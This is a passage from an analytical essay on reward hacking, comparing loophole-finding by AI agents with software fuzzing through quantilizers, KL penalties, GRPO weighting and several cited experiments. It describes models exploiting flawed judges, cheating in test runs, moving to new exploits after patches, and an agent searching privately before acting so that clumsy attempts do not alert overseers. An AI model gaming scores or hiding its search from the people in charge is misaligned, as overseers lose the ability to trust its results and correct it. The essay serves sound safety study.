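The bounded-search objection holds for rare options when a single agent draws its plans at random. It is much weaker for a company that runs millions of sessions, since some session will probably come across a one-in-a-million option. But the sessions do not form one search. A fuzzer saves what it finds, while a loophole found in one session is usually lost when the session ends, unless agents share their work or the developers train on the results.

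Even a search over a few dozen candidates can find one that is scored too high. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. A scoring system predicts how well each candidate action will turn out, and the robot takes the highest-scoring one. The more candidates it compared, the more often it chose one whose predicted score was too high. With 75 candidates, spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions helped only modestly.

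Training also takes more hits than fuzzing, which has to trigger a flaw only once. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a model collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before exploitation set in. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untrained model fell into any of the 14 patterns, about one in 9,200. At that rate, collecting 234 rewards would take more than two million responses, or 28 times the length of a run, even if the judge accepted every exploit. The rate would rise, however, as training reinforced the pattern.

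Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in a short round of preliminary training. No run without this step led to exploitation. In one such run, only five of 76,800 responses contained a tracked pattern.

This is some of the best evidence for the bounded-search objection, because the judges had serious flaws and an ordinary amount of search did not exploit them. But all six runs led to exploitation when two patterns together made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples in the preliminary training. The model was also small, and a larger or longer training run could reveal other loopholes.

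### Reward as a guide

Coverage feedback records when an input triggers new behavior, even if that behavior is useless, while a reward signal measures only how well an answer scored. If a loophole takes three steps and earns no reward until the last, a coverage-guided fuzzer might keep an input that completes the first step, but reward alone would not reinforce that step. In this respect, a reinforcement-learning system can explore less effectively than a coverage-guided fuzzer such as AFL.

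Reward is a more direct guide to loopholes than coverage is to bugs. Following coverage can lead a fuzzer through a lot of harmless code, while training reinforces a loophole that earns even partial credit.

How strongly it does so depends on the difficulty of the task. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. In a group of eight answers, of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer receives a weight of

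√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An exploit that is the only accepted answer out of eight gets a weight of 2.47, but if the judge accepts six, each accepted answer gets only 0.54. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved only once or twice in eight tries. On easier problems, the model did not adopt patterns even at exposures well above those that led to exploitation on hard ones. This kind of training is therefore most likely to reinforce loopholes when honest success is rare.

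Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with other searches that generated the same number of strategies. Reinforcement learning found 61.25% of the historical loopholes, against 53.75% for the single pass without feedback. This gain is far smaller than the gap between AFL and blind fuzzing on GNU patch. Feedback had a larger effect on how far the model pushed a loophole. In a simulation of social-media engagement, reinforcement learning reached a score about 25 times as high as repeated prompting.

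Agents can also learn from feedback without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play series of text-based games with planted loopholes, and let them remember earlier games. The models often needed several wins and losses before they found a loophole. Once a model had used one, it almost always used one again. Two of the five models never used one in this setting.

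### Where the search starts

Fuzzers test programs on inputs that no person would write, while language models start from human-like options. This difference is the strongest part of the bounded-search objection. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, worked out how much protection a human-like starting point could give.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces Taylor's *quantilizer*, an agent that tries to do well without picking the best option. It starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

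The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, and their new probabilities must add up to 1. Each therefore becomes 1/q times as likely, while the rest drop to zero. If p is an action's original probability, its new probability is at most

p / q

With q = 0.01, an action that had a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen now has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. The expected harm also grows at most a hundredfold. According to *When to use quantilization*, no other method achieves a higher expected score while keeping every action within the same limit.

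An agent that draws n plans and takes the best has a similar limit, which is the most exact form of the bounded-search objection. A plan that has probability p on each draw appears among the n draws with probability at most np, so an agent that draws 50 plans will choose a one-in-a-million plan at most once in 20,000 decisions on average.

The limit protects only against options that are already rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's likely plans exploit a loophole, and all of them score higher than the honest plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then choose an exploit every time. Some agents cheat in several percent of test runs, so a 1% rate is realistic.

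The limit also grows over repeated choices, and MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely, which is too high a limit to be useful in practice.

### Whether training preserves the protection

Reinforcement learning changes the starting distribution itself, and nothing in its basic form stops a rare option from becoming common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, while R1-Zero, which developers made from V3 by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This comparison is only suggestive because it covers one model family and one test, but the rise is consistent with the loss of a protective starting point.

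Developers can penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages how much more likely the trained model's choices have become. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, but some recent projects, it notes, leave it out. Lyu and colleagues also trained without it.

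Because the KL divergence is an average, it does not cap the probability of any single option. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log2(100), or 6.6 bits, from its base distribution. A trained model with the same divergence could choose an option with a one-in-a-million base probability about 38% of the time, while the quantilizer would choose it at most 0.01% of the time. A KL penalty therefore gives much weaker protection than the quantilizer does.

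Other work raises two more problems:

- The starting model only imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to an imitation does not guarantee staying close to what the people themselves would do.
- Developers have to choose the strength of the penalty. *MONA* (2025) points out that this is hard, especially if nobody can detect reward hacking when it happens.

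*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also provides evidence that a better penalty can work. Its penalty keeps the situations an agent gets into close to those of the original agent, instead of comparing only the actions they choose. In the paper's experiments, this could prevent reward hacking while improving true performance. Training can therefore preserve some protection, but only if developers build it in.

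### What agents know

The agent's knowledge gives it an advantage over the fuzzer, because one guess based on reading the code may be as useful as a billion blind ones. The number of trials alone is therefore weak evidence for or against premise 4.

A human-like starting distribution is also less reassuring because of what language models learn from human writing. People have spent centuries looking for gaps in tax codes and contracts, and their writing about it is in the training data. A model that generates the kinds of plans a person might propose will seldom produce a plan to flood the workplace, but it may well produce one to edit a test. Its starting distribution protects mainly against options that would seem bizarre to people, because it already includes ordinary forms of cheating.

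### Selection without an adversary

Measured cheating rates range from below 1% to above 60%, so premise 5 is false if it means that every agent uses every loophole it finds. Whether agents tend to look for loopholes is part of a longer dispute about how far AI safety resembles computer security.

Yudkowsky's dialogue supports the comparison. When one character suggests that security is hard because programmers face intelligent adversaries, the other answers, "What matters isn't so much the “adversary” part as the optimization part." Any process that selects for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody intends harm.

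*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) supports this with simple mathematics. A random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but if we select the largest of a million such numbers, it almost certainly exceeds 4. Garrabrant writes that "any optimization at all messes with small probabilities and errors drastically".

The amount of optimization still matters a great deal. The largest of 50 numbers exceeds 4 only 0.16% of the time. Another of Garrabrant's examples involves drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and choosing the one farthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the chosen one is near 1 about 51% of the time and near 0 otherwise. Changing the target to 0.501 reverses these odds, so the small error hardly matters. With 1,000 numbers, the same change lowers the chance of choosing a number near 1 from 93% to 7%. With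 a million, it almost always moves the choice from near 1 to near 0. A small mistake in a goal can therefore have little effect under weak search but determine the outcome under strong search, much as the bounded-search objection implies.

Other alignment researchers reject the comparison with computer security. In security, a defense that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers learn to avoid it. Training has no opponent looking for ways around a method that gives models good values 99% of the time. Users do try to trick deployed models into misbehaving, but the models usually aren't trying to trick themselves. These researchers also consider it unreasonable to demand that a system withstand every possible input, since no person could. They think it matters more whether the system steers toward or away from situations that would corrupt it.

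Another criticism of arguments from the size of a space comes from Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI*, which compares some predictions of AI catastrophe with the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare to evolve. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random, and many useful proteins resemble each other. Gyges concludes that "it does not matter how large the fitness landscape is", provided that a search can move uphill in it. Developers likewise build new AI systems from human data and earlier systems. In Gyges's words, "we are searching from where we are", so the vast number of possible dangerous minds does not show that developers are likely to build one.

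The same criticism weakens the simplest form of the bounded-search objection, because an agent may be able to reach a loophole through gradual improvements, just as evolution reaches a useful protein.

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues partly support both sides. Training led some models to answer mathematics problems with a "{" even though no adversary was involved, which supports Yudkowsky's point about selection. But this happened only when the model already produced an exploit often enough, the judge accepted it and honest answers rarely succeeded. The judge that almost never accepted an exploit also resisted exploitation in all six runs, whereas a security system might fail against attackers who keep adapting.

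### Whether repairs last

Fixing a software flaw usually removes it, although the fix can introduce new ones. Yudkowsky expects patches to an AI agent's goals to work less well. In his example, if designers forbid the agent with the cauldron to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents, which build more agents, and together they flood the workplace. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), each fix to a real system tends to bring out a new form of gaming that nobody was monitoring.

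Experiments have reproduced this pattern. Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by blocking one exploit with a rule in each of four runs. The model switched to a different exploit every time, and exposure had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs. Liu and colleagues turned each successful loophole into a new rule, and the model moved on to subtler loopholes. Their training gave the highest rewards to strategies that obeyed all the added rules and beat the best earlier score, so it rewarded finding the next loophole.

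The contrast with software is smaller than it seems. Fixing one bug leaves the others in place, and a fuzzer that keeps running will find the next easiest. How much a fix helps depends on how much harder the next bug is to find. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 accepted responses per step took hold within 300 steps. If patches remove everything above such a threshold, a search of fixed size may find nothing else, but a larger one could.

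Some repairs also remove a whole class of exploits. *Maco-RL* reports deleting the version history that exposed solutions, along with leftover copies of the code, and restoring protected test files before scoring. *MONA* considers patching a reasonable strategy for current systems but warns that it depends on someone noticing the problem. Future agents might misbehave in ways that nobody can trace or even recognize.

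### Severity and reversibility

Premise 6 is the weakest premise for anyone who expects bounded search to lead to extreme outcomes. A search can find an edge case without finding the worst one, just as someone can crash a program without taking control of it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a language model rated the strategies for severity on a scale from 1 to 4. On the historical rules, strategies found by reinforcement learning averaged 1.93 for severity and scored 2.80 for feasibility. Those found by an evolutionary search over prompts averaged 2.95 for severity but scored only 1.91 for feasibility. Liu and colleagues think the evolutionary search scored higher on severity because it invented implausible details.

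How much the best score rises as a search grows depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 options is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9, so searching 20,000 times as many options only roughly doubles the distance. But if a score ten times as high is only ten times as rare, the best of a million options will typically score about 20,000 times as high as the best of 50. Fuzzing provides no evidence about which pattern an agent's options follow, or about how closely harm is related to score.

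Failures also have different consequences for fuzzers and agents. A fuzzer can restart the program after a crash, so its millionth failure does no more harm than its first. An agent can do permanent damage, for example by deleting the only copy of a file. This limits how much it can search, because it cannot try millions of plans on a live system, and a clumsy first attempt may alert the people in charge. However, it can do much of its searching where failures do little harm, such as in a test environment or in its written reasoning, and then act only once.

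It is therefore risky to rely on an agent failing to find something when its actions can't be undone. Yudkowsky's dialogue argues that developers should not build an AI system whose search would harm them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to find nothing. It recommends that a system that discovers a new ability wait for an operator's approval, instead of relying on the operator to stop it in time. Developers can follow this advice without knowing how many loopholes exist or how quickly an agent would find them.

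### Where the analogy holds

The table rates each point of comparison by how well evidence from fuzzers carries over to agents.

| Point of comparison | Analogy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common or signposted flaws | Holds for untested systems | Developers may have removed the easy flaws from older ones |
| Goals and software | Holds for scores awarded by code, weakens elsewhere | A loophole must also score well |
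| Number of trials | Weakens for one agent, holds better for training and mass deployment | One agent weighs few plans, and training needs repeated hits |
| Feedback | Weakens | Reward favors what pays and ignores useful novelty |
| Starting distribution | Fails | Language models propose human-like options, although training can shift them |
| Knowledge | Understates what agents can find | Agents can reason toward options that random search would miss |
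| Choice | Fails | A fuzzer reports failures, while an agent may decline to use them |
| Repair | Mostly holds | In both cases, the next easiest flaw remains |
| Reversibility | Fails | Fuzzers can restart after a failure, but agents often cannot |
| Severity | Fails | Reaching an edge case does not imply reaching an extreme one |
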